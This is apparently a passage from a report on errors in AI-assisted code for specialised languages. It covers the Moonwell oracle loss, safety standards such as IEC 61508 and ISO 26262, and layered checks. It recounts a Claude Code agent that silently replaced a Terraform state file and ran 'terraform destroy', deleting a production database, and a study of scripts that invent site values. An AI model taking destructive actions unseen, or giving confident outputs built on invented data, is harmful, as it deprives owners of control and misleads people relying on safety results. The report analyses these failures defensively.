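The incident became famous because the commit message, the note describing the code change, included the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 4.6", but that line doesn't show who chose the wrong feed.

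According to Rekt, Claude improved the handling of signed numbers, avoided deploying the same feed twice, removed an unused import and added the test that the price is above zero. Rekt's list doesn't include the choice of the cbETH feed. Claude or the human contributor may have written that line or copied it from somewhere else. Rekt still concludes that the AI made the error. The list supports a narrower criticism, that Claude worked on a test of the price and didn't notice that the price was wrong by a factor of about 2,000.

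The security auditor who first blamed Claude later accepted that senior developers could have made the same mistake, and criticised the project for not testing rigorously enough (Web3 Is Going Just Great, *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*).

Moonwell's earlier failures support his view. In October 2025, its price feeds differed from exchange prices during a market crash, which led to $1.7 million of bad debt, according to Protos. In November, a feed valued one token, wrsETH, at about 1.65 million ETH, or $5.8 billion. An attacker started borrowing against that price within 30 seconds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great (*Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction*). Behnke (2025), in *Explained*, puts the attacker's gain at about $1 million. Protos doesn't link either failure to AI. A simple upper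 limit on prices would have stopped the November attack, so Moonwell already lacked this kind of check before Claude worked on pull request 578.

AI may have contributed mainly by increasing the amount of code. Protos reports that the contributor's public profile showed more than 1,000 commits in the week before the article, an average of about one every ten minutes, day and night. Many commits are tiny or automatic, but no team could review changes carefully at that rate.

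Ohtamaa also gave the pull request back to Claude and asked which oracle address was incorrect and why. This is much easier than ordinary review, because Claude had been told that one of the addresses was wrong. Even a correct answer wouldn't show that Claude would have found the error unprompted, and it did not find it during the actual work.

The incident is good evidence that an AI-assisted change in a DSL can pass every check and lose a lot of money within minutes, but it does little to show that AI makes more such errors than people do.

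### DataTalks.Club: the wrong state file

DataTalks.Club runs online courses, and its platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards. On the evening of 26 February 2026, its owner, alexeyondata, was using Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon's cloud. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* gives the owner's detailed account.

Terraform keeps a state file listing the cloud resources it manages. The `plan` command compares the configuration with that list, `apply` makes the changes, and `destroy` deletes every resource on the list.

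1. The owner put the new website into the same Terraform set-up as the course platform, which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude had advised keeping them separate.
2. The owner had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the whole course platform as something it had yet to build.
3. Claude ran `plan` and then `apply`. The owner saw a long list of new resources and stopped the command, but by then Terraform had created some duplicates.
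4. The owner asked Claude to find the duplicates with Amazon's own command-line tool and delete only those. Meanwhile, the owner copied the old Terraform folder, including the state file, to the new computer.
5. Claude unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. The owner didn't notice.
6. Claude announced that it would run `terraform destroy`, because this was cleaner than deleting the resources one by one. The owner thought this made sense and didn't intervene.
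7. Terraform deleted the live database, the network, the servers and the load balancers. The automatic backups of the database disappeared with it.

Amazon's support team found a copy, not visible to the owner, of the database and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table had 1,943,200 rows. To get help quickly, the owner had moved to a support plan that adds about 10 percent to the bill.

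This was a fault in operating a DSL tool, not in generated code. Nothing in the account suggests that the configuration files were wrong. `validate` would probably have accepted them, and a security scan, which looks for problems like those in the earlier Terraform studies, would not have prevented the loss. If that evening's state file had still been in place at step 6, the same command with the same configuration would have removed only the duplicates.

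A useful check therefore has to examine what the command is about to do. Terraform normally does this by listing the resources it will destroy and waiting for the user to type "yes". The owner's timeline mentions an "auto-approve" command, an option that skips this confirmation. The list would have included the live database, which the owner would probably have recognised even at 11 p.m.

| Check | What happened |
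|---|---|
| Advice to separate the projects | Claude gave it, and the owner overruled it |
| Reading the plan before `apply` | The owner left this to Claude and noticed the problem partway through |
| Confirmation before `destroy` | Automatic approval skipped it |
| Protection against deleting the database | Not strong enough to stop the command |
| Backups | Terraform's command deleted them with the database |
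| Test that backups can be restored | The owner had not fully tested this |

The owner accepts the blame, and a tired administrator could have made the same mistake without an agent. But the agent made the mistake harder to catch, because the owner approved a sensible-looking command with an outdated idea of what it would affect. Someone who had replaced the state file by hand would have known that it had changed. The owner has since stopped letting agents run Terraform commands, and has added deletion protection, separate backups and a nightly test that restores the database and counts the rows in one table.

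### Faults that may never become public

These two incidents can't show how often AI-assisted work in specialised languages goes wrong, because nobody has counted the similar changes that went well. They also became public for reasons that rarely apply in a factory. Moonwell's code and transactions are visible to anyone, its customers lost money, and security researchers compete to explain such losses. The owner of DataTalks.Club chose to publish what happened.

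Even for public incidents, the count depends on whether someone recorded that AI took part. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the Moonwell loss in its monitor of AI incidents on the grounds that reports explicitly named an AI system as co-author (OECD: *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell*, 2026). If the contributor had deleted the co-author line from the commit message, the case might not be in the monitor. BlockSec's analysis of the same loss doesn't mention AI.

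BlockSec's report for that week also covers PearlDriver, a blockchain game that lost about $40,000. Its developers had switched off Solidity's protection against overflow, which is when a number grows too large for its storage and wraps round to a small one. An attacker ordered so many game tokens that the calculated price wrapped round to less than a cent. BlockSec doesn't say whether a person or a model wrote the code, so researchers can't use the case to compare the two.

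A monitor can also overstate the role of AI. The OECD entry's title calls the fault an "AI-generated code error", and its AI-generated summary describes Claude as co-author of the faulty code. Both descriptions go beyond the public evidence about the line that caused the loss, as Rekt's list of contributions shows.

In industrial control, outsiders rarely see the program. If a conveyor stops because a timer in the program is set incorrectly, the factory may log an hour of downtime while an engineer changes the timer and restarts the line. The log and the program might not record that a model wrote the original version. Suppliers and customers may also have agreed to keep such problems confidential. A serious injury is more likely to lead to an official investigation, but investigators may look at guards, training and maintenance without asking who wrote the code.

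Chip designers find most faults before manufacture and have little reason to publish them. A fault that reaches customers may be discovered years later, and the manufacturer can sometimes work around it in software. A report of a medical equipment failure may describe what the device did to a patient without tracing the fault to a line of code, let alone to its author. Finding no cases in incident databases would therefore be only weak evidence that AI-written code in these fields is safe.

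### How well people catch errors in AI-written code

In both incidents a person could have stopped the error. Experiments can measure how often people stop such errors, but the best-known early one concerned mainstream languages and a model that is now very old. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people security-related programming tasks, mostly in Python, JavaScript and C. Some could use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model. Those with the assistant generally wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts produced fewer vulnerabilities.

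Assistants have improved so much since then that the result on code quality is mainly of historical interest. The false confidence may have persisted, because better-looking code may be even more convincing, but the experiment can't settle that. It tested people writing code with an assistant rather than reviewing a finished program, and it didn't compare reviewers who knew a specialised language well with those who didn't.

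Reviewing specialised code takes knowledge of both the language and the equipment or data the code works with, and different people often have each. A maintenance engineer who knows that a worn gripper closes slowly may not know how a Structured Text timer works, and a programmer who understands the timer may know nothing about the gripper. In the Moonwell case, the missing knowledge was about the feed, so even a Solidity expert could have read the ordinary-looking line of configuration and seen nothing wrong.

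People also differ in how closely they check AI-written code. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (Uddin, 2026), a review of earlier research, describes a range from users who inspect and adapt generated code to users who rely on it completely, and reports that people without technical training often rely on it completely. It also cites an analysis by CodeRabbit, which found substantially more major issues in code written with AI help than in human-written code. CodeRabbit sells automated code review, so it benefits from that conclusion. Its analysis counts faults in code but doesn't measure how many of them a careful reader would have caught.

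### Safety scripts that run on invented values

Uddin's own experiment studied what happens when the reader can't check the code at all. It concerns "vibe coding", in which someone describes a program in ordinary language and accepts the result without reading it. The programs were Python calculators for safety questions on building sites, such as whether a trench needs supports. The study therefore has no direct evidence on specialised languages, but it does involve the specialised rules of the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA.

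The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 150 requests in the style of a safety manager, a foreman or a construction worker. Three small models, now old, each wrote a script for every request, and Uddin ran all 450 scripts. Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged whether each script followed the regulations.

| Model | Scripts that ran, of 150 | Ran and correct | Ran but wrong | Share of running scripts that were wrong |
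|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 102 | 66 | 36 | 35% |
| GPT-4o mini | 142 | 62 | 80 | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 140 | 82 | 58 | 41% |

Overall, 45.3 percent of the scripts that ran were wrong. A user who judged the models by whether their scripts ran would have chosen GPT-4o mini, which produced the fewest correct scripts and the most wrong ones that looked finished. Of Claude 3.5 Haiku's unusable scripts, 57 percent crashed, compared with only 9 percent of GPT-4o mini's. The format check in PLCWorld similarly caught most of the weakest model's bad programs but few of the strongest model's.

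One script was meant to tell a foreman whether scaffold planks would hold two people. It assumed that each person weighed 180 pounds and that the plank could carry 500 pounds. Since 360 is less than 500, it printed that the planks were safe for two people. OSHA requires a scaffold to support four times the intended load, which is 1,440 pounds for two people and 720 pounds for one, so the plank isn't strong enough for even one person.

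Another script reached the right verdict by luck. A worker asked whether a guardrail was strong enough to lean on. The script compared a made-up rail strength of 500 newtons with a made-up worker's full weight of about 687 newtons, and correctly reported that the rail was too weak. But it never checked the legal minimum of 890 newtons, so it would have approved the same rail for a worker who weighed 50 kilograms. Someone who tried the script once and knew the right answer would have gained false confidence in it.

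In the third example, a script allowed people into a trench ten feet deep, in soil that can collapse, without protection. The regulations require protection in trenches five feet deep or more, or shallower if there are signs of a cave-in, unless the trench is entirely in stable rock. The script required protection only in trenches deeper than ten feet, a threshold that doesn't appear in the standard.

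About 78 percent of all the scripts relied on invented facts about the site. The share was 65 percent for the safety manager's requests, 82 percent for the foreman's and 87 percent for the worker's. Uddin designed the worker's requests to leave out important measurements, which explains part of that difference. Uddin's instructions also told the models to fill in any missing values so that the scripts could run without a user, so these figures don't measure how often models invent values without being told to.

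The error rate is uncertain too. The judging model had no copy of the regulations and relied on its training. Two software developers graded 90 of the scripts and mostly agreed with the model, but they weren't safety specialists. Uddin, an authorised OSHA trainer, checked the three examples above against the regulations.

No foreman or construction worker took part, so the study can't show how many of these errors people on a real site would have noticed. The output often contained little that would have helped them. For example, "The scaffold planks are safe for two people" doesn't state the assumed plank strength or reveal that the calculation left out the factor of four. If the script had printed "assumed plank strength: 500 pounds", a foreman could have compared that with the actual plank without reading any Python, but he still couldn't have noticed the missing factor without knowing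 the rule. Almost a third of the scripts gave only a number, such as a maximum load, and no verdict, so the user had to work out what it meant.

Uddin proposes that the model should only extract measurements from the user's request and pass them to calculation code that experts have already checked. If a measurement is missing, the software would prompt the user for it instead of inventing a value. Uddin hasn't built or tested this design. It would prevent a model from leaving out the factor of four, but the model could still misread a measurement, so the user would need to see the values before relying on the answer.

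## What safety engineering requires

Software controlled brakes, reactors and presses long before language models could write it, and several international standards govern how engineers develop such software. These standards assume that programmers make mistakes. They limit how often a failure may endanger someone and set stricter development rules where the possible harm is greater.

### Safety integrity levels

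IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the general standard for electronic systems that carry out safety functions. A safety function is an action that protects people, such as cutting the power to a lift when someone opens the guard door. Engineers work out how much the function has to reduce the risk and assign the function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs).

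| Level | Chance of dangerous failure, if the function has to act at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if it acts more often or continuously | Clean tests to support the second column |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 30,000 |

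The last column applies the 3/p rule to the upper end of each band. For a function that acts continuously, demonstrating even SIL 1 would take about 34 years of operation without a failure, and SIL 4 about 34,000 years.

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole safety function, including the door switch, the wiring and the relay. The draft of Part 1 of the next edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), states that applying the standard to a single part or tool does not give it a final SIL, so it would make no sense to call a coding assistant "SIL 2".

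Engineers can measure the rate at which hardware wears out, but a software fault is present in every copy from the start and causes a failure whenever the inputs trigger it. According to the draft, nobody can generally calculate the probability of such failures. A company may still claim to have reached its target if it has met all the standard's requirements for avoiding and controlling them.

Those requirements come from industrial experience, nearly all of it with human programmers. A procedure that catches tired engineers' mistakes may work less well when a model uses a function block that doesn't exist, or makes the same mistake about a sensor in both the program and its tests. *Desirable properties of software*, an article from the chip maker Analog Devices, describes compliance as the systematic creation of evidence that software has the properties safety requires, and asks whether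 this will still be possible when AI generates the software. Tests and proofs count as evidence whoever wrote the program, but evidence about the design process is harder to supply for AI-written code, because a model's explanation of a line of code may not be the real reason it wrote that line.

### Restricted languages

IEC 61511 adapts the general standard to process plants such as refineries. It distinguishes three types of programming language. A fixed language only lets the user set values, such as an alarm limit. A full variability language, such as C, can express almost any program. Limited variability languages fall between the two. *Limited variability language (LVL)*, from exida, describes them as combining predefined library functions for a particular kind of application, and gives ladder diagrams, function block diagrams and sequential function charts as examples.

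With a limited variability language, a company can usually follow IEC 61511 alone. A full variability language brings in more than a hundred pages of rules from IEC 61508, according to a podcast by the safety consultancy Kenexis. Structured Text, which isn't among exida's examples, has loops and free-form expressions, so it is closer to a full variability language unless the supplier of the safety controller restricts it.

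The standard favours restricted languages because they are easier to check. A plant engineer can compare the diagram row by row with a list of requirements such as "when the level is high, close the inlet valve". The supplier has already tested the more complicated blocks, such as one that acts when two out of three sensors agree.

Part of this reasoning holds whoever writes the program, because a small language rules out some errors. But restricted languages were designed for people who know the plant. The ready-made blocks remove many ordinary programming errors, so those that remain are mostly about the plant, such as the wrong sensor, the wrong limit or a forgotten operating mode. A model that has only a written description of the plant can easily make these mistakes, and the language doesn't prevent them. The blocks are also specialist vocabulary, the property Zhou and colleagues found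 to be most closely linked to failure.

A restricted language saves a human programmer work, but a model can produce C as quickly as a ladder diagram. This makes the more flexible language more tempting, although checking code written in it takes at least as much work as before.

Ed Marszal, the president of Kenexis and a member of the committee that develops IEC 61511, thinks language models will inevitably write programs for safety controllers, though he hasn't tried it. He says the 2003 version of the standard assumed that one engineer would write the specification, a programmer would write the code and someone else would check it, but in practice the same person often wrote both the specification and the code. The committee is simplifying the software rules again for the next version.

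Marszal sees AI as another reason to have one engineer do the whole job. But a model could also provide some of the separation between writing and checking code that projects lacked. If the model writes the code, the engineer can check it against the specification without having to find their own programming mistakes. This works only if the engineer writes the full specification, including the difficult parts.

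### Rating the tool by the damage it can do

Car makers follow ISO 26262, which requires them to rate every software tool they use in safety-related work. Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues explain in *ISO 26262* that this is necessary because an error in a tool can put a fault into the product or leave an existing one undetected. The requirement applies to compilers and code generators as well as to test and analysis tools, according to itemis' *Tool Qualification (ISO 26262)*.

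A tool that can neither introduce an error into a safety-related system nor fail to detect one gets tool confidence level 1 and needs no further evidence. For other tools, the level depends on how likely the company is to prevent or detect the tool's errors.

| Confidence that the company would prevent or detect the error | Tool confidence level | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | No qualification needed |
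| Medium | 2 | Qualification |
| Low | 3 | Qualification with stronger methods |

Qualification means collecting evidence that the tool is trustworthy enough for its purpose. A higher level means the company needs more evidence, not that the tool deserves more confidence.

Suppose a company accepts a coding assistant's program as soon as it compiles. The assistant then belongs at level 3, because it can introduce a dangerous error that no later step is likely to detect. The company would have to qualify the assistant, for instance by assessing how its supplier developed it or testing it against its requirements. That would be very difficult, because the supplier may change the model every few months, the same prompt can produce different programs, and nobody can specify the correct output for every prompt.

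The same assistant could be at level 1 if a strong independent check followed it. ISO 26262 gives no percentage for "high" confidence, but a compiler and test runs alone would hardly qualify, because at least 42 percent of the cases that passed both in PLCWorld were bad. The company would need something closer to the combination of simulation, proof and expert review described below.

The checker itself then needs scrutiny, as the PLC verifier that ignored timers showed. But a checker has a narrow purpose and can stay unchanged for years, so it is far easier to qualify than a language model.

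The check must also be compulsory. *Generation and Verification* (2026), a paper on an assistant for car software, notes that most coding agents decide when to run their checks. It argues that a check the agent can skip is not reliable, so its system also offers the checks as a separate tool that developers can run at any time.

Aviation has similar rules in DO-178C, which covers aircraft software, and its companion DO-330, which covers tools. A tool needs qualification only if it replaces, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. So an aircraft company could use an unqualified AI assistant as long as the company carried out every required check on the resulting code. DO-330 has five qualification levels, with level 1 the strictest. A code generator would need level 1 if its unverified output went into the most critical aircraft software. A checker, which can miss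 errors but not create them, would need level 4 or 5 for the same software.

Meeting a safety standard may be harder in a rare language. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) notes that DO-178C prescribes no programming language but requires a defined and verifiable coding standard. A company using C++ can adopt the MISRA rules and buy a tool that enforces them, but for an in-house DSL it would probably have to write both the rules and the tool.

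### Standards bodies and regulators in 2025 and 2026

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010 and includes requirements for design tools, language translators and test tools (IEC, 2010). It puts a plain text editor in the least demanding class and a compiler in the most demanding one. An AI assistant may appear inside an editor, but it generates code, so it belongs in the same class as a compiler.

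A third edition of IEC 61508 is nearly finished. IEC registered the final text of Part 3, on software, on 1 June 2026, and voting closed on 13 November (IEC, 2026). Part 3 was still unpublished in early December, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition adds an annex on confidence in support tools. In IEC's 2025 draft of Part 3, the annex covers how a company classifies a tool for a particular use, controls its versions and draws on experience with it.

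The new edition mostly leaves AI to other documents. For some AI algorithms, the draft of Part 1 refers readers to ISO/IEC TS 22440, which covers AI that runs inside a safety system. A finished Structured Text program contains no AI, so the ordinary software rules should apply to it, and the AI assistant used to write it should count as a development tool.

Part 1 also introduces minimum levels of independence for people who verify, validate and audit safety work (IEC, 2026). The machinery standard IEC 62061, in a consolidated edition published on 20 March 2026, has requirements on independent software verification. A second AI agent that uses the same model would hardly count as independent.

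The documents that come closest to AI-written code are a report and its successor:

- **ISO/IEC TR 5469.** This technical report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), came out in January 2024. Its scope includes AI that helps to design and develop safety functions. It describes risks and methods but sets no requirements.
- **ISO/IEC TS 22440.** Experts in AI and in functional safety are writing this series together. Its scope adds the use of AI to verify safety functions, according to BSI, the British standards body. Part 1 will contain requirements, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* shows that the German standards body began a project to adopt it on 26 February 2025. Part 3, with examples, was a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

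In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is due to replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. The regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. This rule doesn't apply to a PLC program merely because a model wrote it, if the program then runs unchanged. The manufacturer is still responsible for the safety of the machine.

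Germany's TÜV organisations, which inspect and certify technical products, will start a joint programme in 2027 through which companies can have their AI systems independently tested and certified (Hesse, 2026, *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*). A certificate for an AI system would not show that a particular program it wrote is safe.

### One design for a generated program

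Suppose a factory wants a model to write the program for the gripper from the earlier examples. The lift raises heavy workpieces behind a fence, and an operator sometimes enters through a guard door to clear a jam. The factory could use five layers of protection. (This is an illustration, and a real design would depend on the factory's own risk analysis.)

| Layer | Errors it catches | Errors it can miss | Main cost |
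|---|---|---|---|
| Written requirements | Misunderstood signals, forgotten modes | Situations nobody thought of | An engineer's time |
| Simulation with slow and failed parts | Wrong reactions to faults | Effects the simulator leaves out | Building a model of the machine |
| Proof of critical properties | Rare combinations of inputs | Anything the properties don't cover | Writing properties, studying counterexamples |
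| Hardwired interlock | Commands that move the lift while the door is open | Damage behind a closed door | Hardware, regular tests, false stops |
| Staged release and rollback | Differences between the simulator and the machine | Very rare faults | Slower introduction |

An engineer who knows the machine writes the requirements before anyone prompts the model. They state what every signal means and include these rules:

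- In automatic mode, the lift rises only while the sensor reports a held workpiece.
- If the sensor reports nothing two seconds after the close command, the program records a fault.
- After a fault, the lift doesn't rise until an operator has reset the machine. This applies in manual mode too.

The model's program contains these lines:

```
WaitTimer(IN := GripClose AND NOT PartHeld, PT := T#2s);
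IF WaitTimer.Q THEN Fault := TRUE; END_IF;
LiftUp := PartHeld AND NOT Fault;
```

In the simulator, the program handles slow jaws correctly. If the sensor is stuck off, the program reports a fault after two seconds instead of waiting for ever. But if the sensor is stuck on, the lift rises before the gripper has closed. The engineer adds a requirement that the sensor must report nothing while the jaws are fully open, and the model inserts a line above the last one:

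```
IF PartHeld AND JawsOpen THEN Fault := TRUE; END_IF;
```

The program now passes every simulation, all of which ran in automatic mode. Further down, the section for manual mode contains another line:

```
IF ManualUp THEN LiftUp := TRUE; END_IF;
```

This overwrites the earlier value, so the manual button raises the lift even after a fault. A model checker finds the error when it tries to prove that `LiftUp` and `Fault` are never on together at the end of a scan, because it checks every input, including the button. Adding `AND NOT Fault` to the condition fixes the error.

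When the door opens, the interlock's switch and safety relay cut the power to the lift's motor. A brake that engages without power holds the lift in place, and springs keep the gripper closed. All of this works independently of the program, so the generated code can't override it.

Suppose the interlock meets SIL 2, with less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Even if the program tried to move the lift every time the door was open, the interlock would let this happen less often than about once in 114 years. The engineer can calculate this without knowing how often the program is wrong, which is a great advantage with AI-written code. Similarly, IEC 61511 doesn't allow engineers to assume that a control system not built to safety standards fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

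A worn door switch may cause the interlock to stop the machine unnecessarily. One 15-minute false stop a month would add up to three hours of lost production a year.

To release the new program, the factory first runs it with the lift's motor disconnected and compares its outputs with those of the old program. It then installs the new program on one of its ten machines for a week. At 2,000 cycles a day, a fault that occurs once in 5,000 cycles has a 94 percent chance of appearing in that week, but one that occurs once in 100,000 cycles has only a 13 percent chance.

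Rollback means reinstalling the old program if something goes wrong. The operator should do this only when the machine is empty and in a known position, because the new program may have left stored values that the old one would misinterpret.

These layers are not completely independent. If the engineer believes that the sensor detects a workpiece when it detects only that the jaws have closed, the requirements, the simulator and the proof will all contain the same mistake. The trial on a real machine would probably reveal it the first time the gripper closed without a workpiece. The interlock would protect the operator in the meantime, because it works the same way whatever the sensor detects.

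### Matching the effort to the consequences

Most generated code doesn't need a specification, a proof and a staged release. If a script draws a monthly sales chart, someone can look at the chart and correct the script. Those steps would take longer than drawing the chart by hand, and people would soon ignore rules that required them. Marszal's account of IEC 61511 suggests that even safety engineers can have too much procedure, since the standard's committee has simplified rules that didn't match how projects worked.

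The draft of Part 1 of IEC 61508 does not cover a system that can reduce risk to a tolerable level by itself and requires a safety integrity below SIL 1, the lowest level. It also allows exemptions for simple systems with a dependable record in use.

A rough calculation can help with decisions the standards don't cover. Suppose 10 percent of accepted programs are wrong and an extra check would catch half of those errors. The check then prevents a loss in 5 percent of cases. If a wrong sales chart costs $200 to fix, the check saves $10 on average, which is less than an hour of someone's work costs. If a wrong Terraform file could expose a customer database at a cost of $500,000, the same check saves $25,000 on average.

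The possible loss is hard to estimate correctly. The DataTalks.Club owner combined two projects to save at most $10 a month, and the Moonwell error involved the name of one price feed. Neither decision seemed to need a safety review. A program's access is a better guide to the possible loss than its length or apparent importance. A ten-line script with permission to delete the live database deserves more attention than a thousand-line script that can only read a copy of it.

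Restricting what the code can affect often takes less effort than checking it more thoroughly. Many high-stakes scripts become low-stakes when run from a read-only account. A Terraform agent can be restricted with a deletion lock that it has no permission to remove, which serves the same purpose as a guard-door switch on a machine. Rollback is usually impossible for a smart contract, so its owners could limit how much money it holds during the first few weeks.
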